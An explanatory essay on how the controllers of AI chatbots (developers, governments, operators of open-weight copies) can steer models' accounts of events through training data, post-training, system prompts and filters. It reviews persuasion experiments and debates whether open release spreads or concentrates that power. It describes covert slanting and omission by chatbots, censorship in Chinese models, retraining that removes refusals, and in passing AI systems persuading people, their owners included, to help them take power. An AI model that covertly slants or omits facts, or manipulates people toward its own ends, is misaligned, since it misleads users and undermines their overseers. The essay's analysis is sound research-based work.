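# AI persuasion and control over shared beliefs: developers, governments and open release

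## How a language model comes to give one account of events, and how persuasion is measured

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large amount of text and then writes replies to the text it is given. ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek are chatbots built on such models, and people now ask them things they would once have looked up in a search engine or a newspaper. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), a paper on how safety methods can serve censors, cites a survey of six countries in which weekly use of generative AI rose from 18% to 34% of respondents between 2024 and 2025. The most common use was looking for information.

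Chatbots can also argue, and experiments have found that a few minutes of conversation with one can shift a person's political attitudes. The people who control a widely used model might therefore be able to shape what a whole society believes to be true. Judging whether they could requires understanding how a model comes to give one account of events rather than another, and how researchers measure changes in people's attitudes.

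### Where an answer comes from

In June 1989, Chinese troops opened fire on crowds in the streets around Tiananmen Square in Beijing. Historians dispute the number of dead, and the Chinese government suppresses discussion of the killings. A user who asks a chatbot what happened gets one fluent paragraph. Someone could have determined what that paragraph says through the pre-training text, post-training, the system prompt or the filters on the finished service.

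In pre-training, a model learns to predict text by assigning a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, until those probabilities better fit the collection of training text. If the collection holds thousands of pages on the shootings, a description of them becomes a likely continuation of the question, but not if somebody has removed those pages. Developers already filter this text to remove duplicates, personal data and pornography, using lists of banned words and sites or a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. The same tools can remove accounts of historical events. Chinese companies discard politically "problematic" material at this stage, according to press reports collected by Ball and Hackemann, and the Communist Party's newspaper has put together a "mainstream values corpus" for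 training local models. Intervening at this stage is the most expensive option, because a thorough change means training again from scratch, but it also has the deepest effect, because a model cannot recount an event missing from its training text unless someone supplies the information later.

After pre-training, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training teaches it to answer. The developer may show it sample questions with good replies. Or the developer may ask people to compare pairs of replies, train a second model to predict their preferences, and adjust the first model to produce replies that the second rates highly. Some developers instead use written principles that answers must follow. Whoever writes the samples, picks the raters or drafts the principles decides whether the model is rewarded for answering frankly about June 1989 or for politely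 refusing. China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that removing post-training would not reveal a neutral model, because post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, and the pre-training text had its own omissions and biases. The law firm ZwillGen argues much the same in *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026), a critique of a draft US policy that, on the firm's reading, treats accuracy as a model's natural condition. Steering therefore means a deliberate change to a model that moves its answers toward a chosen view, rather than a departure from neutrality, since nobody can identify a neutral version. It is covert when nobody tells the users.

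The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a chatbot's operator places before the user's question, usually out of the user's sight. An operator could change the answer to the Beijing question with one sentence telling the model to describe the events of June 1989 as the restoration of order. This change leaves the model's weights as they were and costs almost nothing, and the operator can withdraw it the next day. In May 2025, Grok began to insert claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). Ball and Hackemann cautiously attribute Grok's political shifts to edits of its system prompt. Many products also search the web and paste the pages they find alongside the question, so the choice of pages shapes the answer.

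Filters are separate programs that check the question before it reaches the model or the answer before it reaches the user. Financial Times journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping, which was then replaced by a refusal. DeepSeek's official app interrupts or overwrites answers on Tiananmen in the same way, according to Lin. Because filters like these mostly block answers, a controller who wants a slanted account that reads like any other answer has to use the training or the prompt.

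The US government recognizes nearly the same list. Federal agencies buying language models may request extra information from sellers about pre-training and post-training activities, system-level prompts, and the kinds of output that moderation and safety filters restrict. This guidance appears in a White House budget office memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025).

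### Who can reach each place

Users can access a closed model only through its developer's service or a licensed host, and the weights stay on those companies' machines. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. News reports often call such models "open-source", though strictly that term also requires openness about code and data. A derivative model is an open-weight model that a third party has changed and passed on.

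| Place | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training text | The developer | The original developer; others can add training on new text but do not choose the original collection |
| Post-training | The developer, and customers to the extent that it sells them a retraining service | Anyone with the weights, the skill and enough computing power |
| System prompt | The developer, and companies that build products on its service | Whoever runs the copy |
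| Filters | The developer, and companies that build products on its service | Whoever runs the copy, who may also leave them out |

A controller is anyone who can change a model's weights, instructions or filters for its users, and a single chatbot may have several. Vought's memo allows for this by letting agencies ask a seller that did not develop the model to disclose any classifiers, system prompts, retraining or filters it has added. Governments rarely make such changes themselves. Instead, as Ball and Hackemann point out, they write rules that the companies controlling the models must obey in order to operate. People who publish text on the web also have some indirect influence, since their pages may end up in a model's training data.

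DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from China, illustrates the table. In Lin's account, part of its censorship is in the weights and part is in the official app's filters. Someone who downloads the weights and runs the model at home avoids the app's filters but not the trained reluctance. Some independent groups have retrained the model on factual answers to the questions it used to avoid, and others have located and removed the parameters most closely tied to refusals. They report that the resulting models refuse less and reason about as well as before. Neither method inherently favors candor, and a group with other aims could retrain the same weights toward a different slant. With a closed model, outsiders cannot tell whether a refusal comes from the weights or from a filter.

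### Persuasion, manipulation and shared facts

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Influence that bypasses a person's judgment, for instance by exploiting fear, also counts as manipulation on most accounts. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, instead use "persuasion" for both and call the honest kind rational persuasion. They class a model's output as manipulative if it exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to impair a person's decision-making.

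They also concede that the distinction is hard to apply in practice. A fitness coach may cite sound evidence for exercise and shame the client about their body in the same session. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reviews theories that define it as hidden influence, trickery or pressure, and gives nagging and guilt trips as counterexamples to the hidden-influence theory, because people notice both.

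The same entry allows that presenting accurate information selectively might be manipulative, which is the awkward case for language models. An answer about June 1989 could consist entirely of true sentences about soldiers killed by the crowds and never mention the people killed by the soldiers. A reader could check every sentence and still come away with a false picture. Whether that counts as manipulation seems to depend on whether someone made the selection on purpose and hid the purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, hold that covert influence is objectionable because its purpose is concealed. The chatbot in their own experiment is a borderline case, because it argued with facts and evidence but was instructed not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

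A change in someone's attitude does not show which kind of influence caused it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts the manipulative cues in a model's messages separately from the shifts in participants' beliefs and behavior. It calls the shifts "persuasive efficacy" because honest and manipulative arguments may both have contributed to them.

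Changing an opinion is also different from changing what a person takes as fact. Someone could accept the factual claim that Chinese troops fired on unarmed people and still hold the opinion that the government was right to send them in. During the 2016 US election campaign, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues showed people journalists' fact-checks of Donald Trump (*Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*). People's factual beliefs became more accurate, even among his supporters, but their attitudes toward him did not measurably change. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found that people agreed with the AI more often on a fact-checking task than on an opinion task. Many persuasion experiments record agreement with statements of opinion, so their results don't directly show changes in factual belief.

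Shared notions of truth are the factual claims that people who disagree politically still take for granted. Two Americans may disagree about tariffs on Chinese goods while both assume that the Chinese army fired on the crowds in 1989. These claims can be false, since a population that hears the same false account everywhere will share it. *Most Americans say Republican and Democratic voters cannot agree on basic facts* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports that eight in ten US adults said voters of the two parties disagree on basic facts as well as on policy, while 18% said they can agree on the facts. The survey asked for people's impressions of one another, and people may agree on more facts than they think. *Truth Decay* (Kavanagh and Rich, 2018) lists growing disagreement about facts and a blurring of the line between opinion and fact as separate trends. A language model could in principle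 strengthen or weaken either trend.

### How experimenters measure a persuasive effect

Experimenters measure persuasion by randomly assigning people to a persuasive conversation with a model or to a comparison group, then comparing attitudes afterwards. Without the comparison group, they couldn't tell whether the conversation caused a change. If a hundred people like rent control better after chatting with a model about it, the cause may be news that broke in the meantime, or the slight variation in people's answers when they are asked the same question twice. People who volunteer for such a chat may also be unusually open to the idea. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the conversation, so the persuasive effect is the difference between their average attitudes afterwards. Measuring attitudes beforehand as well shows whether the groups started level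 and makes the estimate more precise.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used this design in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). UK adults rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale, talked with a model for two to ten turns, and then rated the statements again. The comparison group had no persuasive conversation.

The meaning of a persuasion result depends on what the comparison group does. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, that group read information cards that leaned toward one side, so the effect is what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave everyone the same persuasive chatbot and randomized only what the screen disclosed about it. Attitudes in the group that saw no disclosure moved by 12.6 points, but no group went without persuasion, so that figure is a before-and-after change and not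 strictly a persuasive effect. The 6.8-point gap between people who learned the chatbot's purpose and people who saw only an "AI-generated" label is a difference between randomly assigned groups.

Researchers report persuasive effects in several units, and an invented example shows how they relate. Twenty people rate the statement "The city should cap rents" from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). Ten have just talked with a model that argued for the cap, and the other ten have talked with it about the weather.

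| Group | Ratings | Average | Above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 10, 10, 45, 45, 45, 55, 55, 60, 85, 90 | 50 | 5 of 10 |
| Rent cap | 20, 20, 55, 55, 55, 65, 65, 70, 95, 100 | 60 | 8 of 10 |

- **Points on the 100-point scale.** The averages differ by 60 − 50 = 10 points.
- **Percentage points on a yes-or-no item.** Count a rating above 50 as a yes. Support is 50% in one group and 80% in the other, a difference of 30 percentage points.
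- **Standard deviations.** The standard deviation measures how widely ratings spread around their average. Take each rating's distance from the average, square it, average the squares and take the square root. For the weather group the squares average 625, so the standard deviation is 25, and the effect is 10 ÷ 25 = 0.4 standard deviations.

A standard deviation of 25 points is realistic, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr equate 3.7 points with 0.15 standard deviations, which implies about the same figure. Expressing effects in standard deviations lets readers compare studies that used scales of different lengths, but the result also depends on how much opinions vary in the population. Among people who already mostly agreed with one another, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points, the same ten points would equal 0.8 standard deviations.

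The 30-percentage-point difference depends heavily on how close people's ratings were to the cutoff. Three of the ratings in the weather group are 45, just below the cutoff, and their counterparts, ten points higher, are above it. If those three ratings had been 30, the same ten-point shift would have produced no difference on the yes-or-no item.

The same thing happens with real data. Velez and colleagues report that a single openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points on their five-point scale. On a yes-or-no version of one question, the effect was 21 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, given chance variation) of 16.9 to 24.9. For that version, they counted support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote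 in favor and every neutral or opposed answer as a vote against, so a participant who went from neutral to mildly supportive counts as a whole vote gained.

Hackenburg and colleagues use "pp", the usual abbreviation for percentage points, to mean points on their 100-point scale. An effect of 10 pp in their paper means that the average rating was ten points higher than in the comparison group, not that one person in ten changed sides.

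## Two views of how much power a persuasive model gives whoever controls it

Experiments can show that a model changes minds in conversation, but they don't settle how much power this gives whoever controls it. Writers who accept the same results disagree. Some think a controller could shift beliefs across a whole society without most people noticing. Others think the effect mostly disappears once people are free to ignore the chatbot.

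### The worried view

Few worried writers set out their case step by step, but most versions of it rest on four premises and a conclusion:

1. Language models can change people's beliefs in conversation.
2. A few models answer a large share of people's questions.
3. A model's controller can change what it tells its users.
4. Users rarely notice such a change, and many of them take the answers to be neutral.
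5. So a controller can move beliefs across a society.

Premise 1 has the most direct evidence. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested models against champion debaters and professional canvassers and found the models more persuasive.

Premise 2 is about where people get their information. A search engine returns a list of pages, and the user reads one or several of them, whereas an AI assistant reads the pages and writes a single answer. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, think models may one day replace search engines as the main way people access the web.

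Hardly anyone disputes premise 3, since companies change their models' training, system prompts and filters all the time. They also choose the model's character. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, note that a developer can set out a chatbot's intended values and priorities in one document, and that the result is usually one friendly assistant with the same default manner for everyone.

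Premise 4 is that users rarely notice a change and think of the answers as neutral. They rarely notice because each user sees one answer and has no unaltered copy of the model to compare it with. As for neutrality, Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to opposing views on policy when they heard that an AI had written them. Zakary Tormala, one of the researchers, attributes this partly to a belief that AI has no persuasive intent and no inherent bias. That belief would be most useful to a controller who did intend to persuade.

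The conclusion is about what a controller could do, but a controller also needs a reason to do it. Velez and colleagues suggest that AI companies are more likely to push policies they have a stake in, such as universal basic income, than to take sides on abortion. People in the industry have explored universal basic income as a response to jobs lost to AI.

### How the argument changed between 2020 and 2026

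*Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) presented an early version of this view, when chatbots could barely hold a conversation. Kokotajlo imagined political movements, advertisers and governments using AI to work out which messages succeed with which people. One such tool was a chatbot with millions of daily users, built to keep them talking and later retrained to persuade them that certain governments are good or certain conspiracy theories false. He expected some groups to get much better tools than others, but he thought defenses would improve too. He predicted "a deterioration of collective epistemology, but not a massive one", meaning that societies would become somewhat worse at working out what is true.

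*Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) focused on the relationship between a person and a machine rather than on the message. It described three systems. The most powerful could win the trust of a person who had been warned that it might be lying. The second was a companion with about as much influence as a charismatic, opinionated partner. The third, an assistant, is the most like the products people use now. It gives correct and useful answers on everyday matters, where the user can check them. Because of that record, the user also relies on it where they can't check, lets it summarize the news, and eventually finds it hard to switch to anything else.

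Barnes gave the assistant a 30% chance of becoming technically possible at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans, and the most powerful persuader a 15% chance, though she called these "very made-up numbers". Sceptics could still use her argument that evolution should have left few easy ways for a stranger to change someone's mind in a short conversation, since human ancestors who were easy to manipulate would have lost out to those who weren't. But existing persuaders have very little time with each person, and friends and spouses, who have plenty, probably influence people much more. On this view, an AI system could have a large influence without being unusually good at arguing, because people spend so much time with it.

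Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, focused on persuasive skill, predicting in an October 2023 post that AI would out-persuade humans long before it surpassed them in general intelligence. Tadepalli (2026) quotes the post in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* to show that people at the top of the industry share the worry. The following summer, the journalist Jeremy Kahn discussed the less dramatic possibility that biases in AI products shape opinion without users knowing it, in *AI with hidden biases may be subtly shaping what you think* (2024).

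Both concerns continue. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, written for the research organization Forethought, Linch (2026) is mainly concerned with AI systems that would persuade people to help them take power. The people they deceive may include their owners. Velez and colleagues describe a worry that a company could steer what millions of users believe by quietly favoring some sources or arguments over others. The numbered argument is of this second kind, and it doesn't require an AI system that has its own aims or argues better than any human.

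### Winning arguments, setting facts and leaving things unsaid

"Moving beliefs" could mean three different powers, and the arguments for them do not all rest on the same premises. Suppose a country is about to vote on building nuclear power stations.

One voter tells a chatbot that they oppose the nuclear power plan. The chatbot makes the case for nuclear power and answers each objection, and after ten minutes the voter is less opposed. The chatbot's controller has persuaded the voter through argument, which is the kind of influence most persuasion experiments measure. This required a good deal of cooperation from the voter, who had to raise the subject, keep reading and give up some of a view they already held. The voter could also see that the chatbot had taken a side.

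Another voter has no firm opinion and asks how many people the Chernobyl disaster killed. About 30 people died in the explosion or of radiation sickness in the following months, while estimates of eventual cancer deaths run from a few thousand to tens of thousands. If the model gives only the lowest figure, or only the highest, the voter will weigh later arguments about safety with that figure in mind. The controller has then set the facts the voter starts from, without the model arguing for anything. Linch also counts changing what people think others believe or will do as a form of persuasion. Such beliefs can make themselves true, as when each general joins a coup because he expects the rest to join. A chatbot that tells voters the plan is sure to pass might discourage the plan's opponents from voting.

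Whoever controls a model can make it leave things out. A third voter asks for the main ways to cut the country's carbon emissions, and the reply covers wind, solar, insulation and electric cars but not nuclear power. Everything in the reply is true, and the voter may never notice the omission.

Users can dispute an argument or look up a number, but they can find an omission only by comparing the answer with another source, and sometimes they can't make that comparison. Google's chatbot, then called Bard, refused to answer questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian that it answered in English, according to research that Ghosh and colleagues cite. A person who read only Russian could see the refusal but not that English speakers were getting an answer.

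Omission is also the most limited of these powers. It can keep people from learning something, but it can't by itself give them a particular belief, and it fails with anyone who already knows what is missing. A voter who lives next to a reactor will notice that the list leaves out nuclear power. Omission should work best on distant events, unfamiliar subjects and people too young to remember. Setting the facts is somewhere in between, because a false or one-sided figure does give people a definite belief, but they could check the figure.

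Several writers think that choosing which information people see matters more than arguing openly. Kokotajlo suspected in 2020 that selective reporting was a much bigger problem than fake news. Badouard (2026), in *« IA, dis-moi pour qui voter »* ("AI, tell me whom to vote for"), reads the laboratory studies as evidence that chatbots influence people mainly through the information they select and how they present it. Ghosh and colleagues argue that small nudges, such as a selective set of facts or an assumption built into an answer, can add up to significant influence.

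### The sceptical view

Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that models are persuasive and calls this the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is hard, he argues, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Tadepalli makes a similar case about experiments. Participants have volunteered to read long messages full of information, whereas a doorstep canvasser has to get people to listen before making any argument. The participants' willingness suggests that they don't hold their beliefs very strongly, and they trust the chatbot as a source from the start. Tadepalli calls this "easy-mode persuasion".

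This objection is aimed at premise 1 (that models change beliefs in conversation). Both writers deny that the experimental results hold when nobody has paid people to listen, though neither disputes the results themselves. The objection also exposes a gap between premise 1 and premise 2 (that a few models answer much of what people ask). The evidence for premise 1 comes from conversations about politics in which the model was trying to persuade, but the questions in premise 2 are mostly about recipes, homework, spreadsheets and holidays. Few users ever raise any particular political topic, as Velez and colleagues note, so a model could answer half of a country's questions and still have hardly any conversations like those in the experiments.

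Another objection is that people have other sources. They read newspapers, argue with relatives and can ask a competing chatbot the same question. On this view, premise 2 may be true as a claim about questions but does not matter much, because a model can answer most of people's questions without supplying most of what they believe. Research in media sociology supports this objection. As Badouard recounts, work since Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld in the 1950s has found that the media rarely change opinions directly. People want to belong, so they move toward the opinions of those around them. The media reach them through "opinion leaders", the members of a group who follow the news and bring it up for discussion.

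Competition between companies might also protect users. If one popular model leaned left and another leaned right, their influence on the public as a whole could partly cancel out. The concern therefore holds only if one model dominates or several models share a slant. A shared slant might come from similar training text, or from a government that gives every company the same instructions.

Sceptics can also argue that users leave a product they find biased. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot which brings up politics unprompted, as Grok did with South Africa, risks detection and lower use, and they expect open persuasion to provoke a consumer backlash and to be easier to regulate. This contradicts the first half of premise 4, that users rarely notice. It also qualifies premise 3, because a controller who can change the answers may lose customers by doing so. Commercial pressure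 also makes it difficult to move the whole public toward one view. Users trust agreeable chatbots more and rate them higher, according to research that Ghosh and colleagues review, so a company that wants to please everyone will tend to tell people on each side that they are right, which hardens their existing opinions.

Tadepalli also argues that if these models were as powerful outside the laboratory as inside it, the results should be visible by now, because every political campaign and intelligence agency can use them. He finds no sign of such results in elections or foreign influence operations. Some writers who worry about AI persuasion accept much of this argument. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings...*, guesses that AI's persuasive ability in the broad sense is between that of an average person and an average professional, giving more weight to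 how little has changed in the world than to the experiments.

The argument from absence is strong against campaigns and propagandists, who must push messages at people who didn't ask for them. It is much weaker against the company that runs a chatbot, because users come to the chatbot with questions. Tadepalli similarly limits his claim to the direct communication of information and opinions, and sets aside cases such as an AI system that controls a platform and manipulates its recommendations.

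### The reply from ordinary questions

The worried side can accept most of these points and answer that a controller doesn't need to win arguments. A person who asks a chatbot about Chernobyl has already given it their attention, so Simon's first obstacle is gone. If they had no view on the number of deaths, the chatbot doesn't have to overcome one either.

They may also have good reason to believe the answer. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay about AI systems with aims that their makers did not intend, argues that it is a mistake to picture persuasion as a salesman at work. Trusting such a system will probably be in people's interest, the essay argues, so the main question becomes whether they notice when something is off. The same reasoning applies to an ordinary chatbot that is slanted on a few subjects. If it is right about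 tax forms and medicine, relying on it is sensible, and that trust makes its slanted answers more believable. Ghosh and colleagues also note that people who catch a model's mistakes in their own field may go on trusting it in fields they can't judge.

Users may also resist an AI's arguments less than a person's. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) told some participants they were chatting with an AI and others that they were chatting with a human, though a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Many participants said that an AI can't really hold an opinion, or that its position is fixed in advance, so they saw little point in trying to change its mind. The topics were everyday ones, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, and people might well defend their political views harder.

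Rival sources may weaken over time. If people get their answers from a model and stop visiting websites, publishers lose advertising and subscriptions, and Sadeddine and colleagues warn that they could produce worse material or stop publishing. Premise 2 would then become truer, which would weaken the objection to it. Opinion leaders also ask chatbots questions. If the person who brings the news to a group of friends got it from a slanted model, their conversation would pass on the slant it was supposed to filter.

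How easily users can leave is less clear. Barnes expected an assistant that knows its user well to be hard to give up. But Velez and colleagues asked participants who already used AI to have their usual chatbot write a "handoff document", which carried their preferences over to the new one. If such a document is enough, users aren't very locked in, though those who haven't noticed a slant would still have no reason to switch.

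The weak point of the reply is the assumption that small influences add up. People forget, and a slant faint enough to escape notice may be too faint to have much effect. A simple model with invented numbers shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose each relevant answer moves a belief by *d* points on a 100-point scale, and a fraction *r* of the accumulated shift is still there when the next relevant answer arrives. After many answers, the shift levels off at

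*d* ÷ (1 − *r*).

With *d* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.8, the shift is 0.5 points after one answer, 0.9 after two and 1.22 after three, and it never exceeds 2.5. With *r* = 0.95, the limit is 10 points, about the size of the effect that the large British experiment found for a single persuasive conversation. The same slight slant could therefore have a trivial or substantial effect, depending on how much people forget between relevant answers.

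How much power a persuasive model gives its controller depends partly on how often users bring up the slanted subject, so the scarcity of political questions matters even if persuasion is gradual. Barnes thought a persuader wouldn't have to convince anyone permanently, so long as people trusted it above other sources and came back before the effect wore off. A daily assistant meets the second condition almost by definition, but using it every day for spreadsheets doesn't bring someone back to a subject like Chernobyl. A controller could compensate by slanting many related subjects at once, but each extra slant gives people another chance to notice.

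The slow version is also harder to test. Tadepalli expects successful persuasion by a campaign to appear as a late swing that the polls partly miss. A slant that worked over years, on people of every party, would produce no late swing, so the absence of one is little evidence against such a slant. Writers who worry about a slow slant can't treat that absence as evidence for it either. The most direct test is a randomized comparison of steered and unsteered chatbots in ordinary use, which Velez and colleagues ran for eight weeks in 2026.

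## Two views of what open release does to that power

The simplest version of the worry involves one controller and one model. Open release, the publication of a model's weights, complicates this because each copy can then have a different controller. Some people see open release as the best protection against a company or government that wants to decide what everyone believes. Others think it hands out a persuasion tool that nobody can take back, or lets a developer spread its own slant through thousands of other companies' products.

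AI companies argued about open release in public in July 2026. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter, asked US policymakers not to restrict open-weight models. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) puts the number of signatories at 235. They include Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, and Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend even though they sell mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic didn't sign, and published its own position three days later. Both texts discuss security, competition and national power but not persuasion or models' accounts of events, so the arguments about belief have to come mostly from older papers and individual advocates.

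### The case that it is a safeguard

The developer of a closed model alone decides how it may answer. Companies that build on published weights can set different limits, and *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives this as its first reason for valuing open release. The paper also warns of monoculture, in which many products depend on one model and share its faults. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in remarks published by the CFA Institute (2026) that people will need many different AI assistants for the same reason they need many different news media. In a speech quoted in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI*, he warned that democracy is in danger if a handful of companies' proprietary systems supply everyone's "information diet".

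This worry extends to governments, because a government that wants to change or block a closed model has only one company to press. Surman (2026), in *Mozilla President*, writes that the US government's suspension of access to Mythos, an Anthropic model, unnerved governments and companies elsewhere. The Trump administration also held up releases by Anthropic and OpenAI on security grounds, and the blog post *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* points out that such a pause would also give officials time to influence how the models describe the world. The post offers no evidence that they did this, but objects that outsiders couldn't tell if they had. To change a model whose weights are public, a government would have to reach everyone who holds a copy.

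Outsiders can also examine an open-weight model and correct it. In October 2026 the company Interpretic AI measured how often one of Alibaba's Qwen models censors answers to political questions in Chinese, then published a version with the censorship removed, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026). Only someone with the weights could have published that version. Anyone can measure censorship in a closed model by questioning it, but the model may change or disappear between tests, while a downloaded copy stays the same.

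Inspecting a model's weights doesn't reveal which texts its developer used or left out, a limit that advocates sometimes overlook. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that tracing a bias to its origin requires access to the training data, which developers of open-weight models often withhold. State propaganda in the training text affects both open and closed models, as Zuckerman explains in *How AI learned to love the Chinese Communist Party*, so publishing the weights doesn't by itself remove it.

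The remaining argument is that open release helps people who live under censorship, because a model on a laptop needs no internet connection, so a censor can't block a question or log who asked it. Warden, in *Why the Chinese Government Taught AI to Lie*, recalls wondering how China would keep forbidden information from its citizens once they could run models on their own computers. He ran a Qwen model on his laptop and asked what had happened at Tiananmen Square. The model described parades and monuments but left out the events of 1989. Meta's Llama, on the same machine, described the killings. As with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen's trained reluctance to discuss such topics is in the weights, so people under censorship need a model that the censor didn't influence, or one that somebody has since modified to remove that reluctance.

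Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, whose signatories include Hugging Face staff and the journalist Maria Ressa, calls openness "an antidote, not a poison" for AI safety. It accepts that people can abuse open models, but argues that people abuse proprietary technology too and that public scrutiny makes technology safer.

### The case that it is a danger

Anyone who can repair a model can also train it to persuade. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, described how few obstacles there are. Users could disable the safety filter on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by deleting one line of code. Retraining a model takes more skill than that, but costs far less than building one. They estimated that the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, while running it cost at most six cents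 for a 750-word prompt. They also cited CounterCloud, an experimental system that found political articles, wrote and published replies, and invented journalists to make the replies look authentic.

Seger and colleagues listed highly effective manipulation and persuasion among the abilities that could justify keeping a model closed, alongside help with biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure. They were writing about models they expected soon, and did not claim that the models of 2023 were already too dangerous to release.

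A developer that keeps its model closed can inspect the data a customer submits for retraining, watch how people use the model and close an account. Once the weights are public, the developer can't do any of this for copies running elsewhere, and it can't recall them. Anthropic made the same point in its July 2026 statement, although it opposes a ban on open-weight models. It wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Even the Microsoft letter describes modified versions as "difficult to trace or reverse".

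Krikorian (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, replies on its behalf in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* He argues that a company can cut off only its own customers, and that the people it fears were never going to be customers. Most of the best open-weight models also come from companies outside the reach of US law. This is a good reply to the idea that one country could keep such models out of circulation. It is less convincing for a model clearly better than anything already public, because the developer could still keep from propagandists something they don't already have.

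Monitoring may also be less useful against persuasion than against other kinds of misuse. Kapoor and colleagues observe that a closed developer would struggle to tell a criminal looking for software flaws from an engineer looking for them legitimately. Political messages pose a similar problem. A student, a tenants' union and a foreign intelligence service could all ask for the best arguments for rent control in the same words.

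Another danger comes from the original developer rather than from people who misuse its model. A company that releases a good model also releases the model's account of the world, which busy developers may leave unchanged. Warden fears that the biases of Chinese models will pass into thousands of applications, and then into web pages that later models learn from. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, describes a Ugandan chatbot, built on a Qwen model, that repeats Beijing's preferred narratives about China and softens criticism of Uganda's own government.

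A state might welcome open release for this reason. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and, in the same speech, for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the government has not decided how to balance the two. Openness and control conflict less over historical narratives than over hacking, because once a company has trained the official account of history into a model, foreigners who download it spread that account at their own expense.

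### Two powers that can move in opposite directions

Control of a model involves two different powers. One is the power to persuade others, which belongs to whoever can run a capable model, tell it what to argue and get people to listen. The other is the power to set the account of an event that a widely copied model gives before anyone else alters the model. Each side tends to treat the two as a single power that open release either spreads or leaves unchecked.

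Open release spreads the power to persuade. A political consultancy, a church or an intelligence service can take the weights and train a model to argue for its positions without anyone's permission. The power to set the starting account spreads only if the people who take copies change the copies' answers. If they don't, that power can become more concentrated than before, because the original developer's account now reaches people who never used its product.

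An invented case shows when this happens. A company's closed chatbot has 10 million users. The company publishes the weights, and 4 million of those users move to other firms' products built on them. Counting those 4 million, the new products serve 50 million people. If a fraction *u* of the 50 million use products that keep the original account of some event, the number of people who would get the company's version if they asked is

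6 million + *u* × 50 million.

With *u* = 0.8 the total is 46 million, more than four times the reach of the closed chatbot. With *u* = 0.05 it is 8.5 million, and the company loses reach by opening its model. The break-even point is *u* = 0.08, so a company could lose control of more than nine-tenths of the copies, measured by users, and still gain a little reach.

LeCun's comparison with the press has the same weakness. Readers get little variety from a thousand newspapers that all print the same agency story, or from a thousand chatbots that all keep the same model's account. Open release allows many accounts, but people still have to write them. Seger and colleagues made a related argument that open release can entrench the original developer, which can absorb outsiders' improvements into its products and hire people who already know its tools. They were writing about commercial influence,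 but a developer's version of history could spread through the same network of products.

The two powers also suit different uses. The starting account comes with an audience, while a propagandist who downloads the same weights has to find one. But the propagandist can give the model new instructions every day, and a developer can't revise copies of weights it has released. The developer's influence through those copies should therefore be greater over settled history than over next month's election. The controller of a closed chatbot has an audience and can change the answers at any time, which is why advocates of openness worry most about closed models.

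Restrictions can also affect the powers differently. If a government banned open release, fewer people could train a persuader, but the remaining closed developers would set the account of the facts that everyone starts from. A technique that made published weights hard to retrain would have a similar effect. It would hinder someone building a propaganda model as much as someone trying to restore facts about a massacre that the original model left out. In a country with one approved chatbot, a foreign open-weight model would weaken the government's control over which facts people see and give some of that control to the foreign developer.

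### The facts on which the two cases turn

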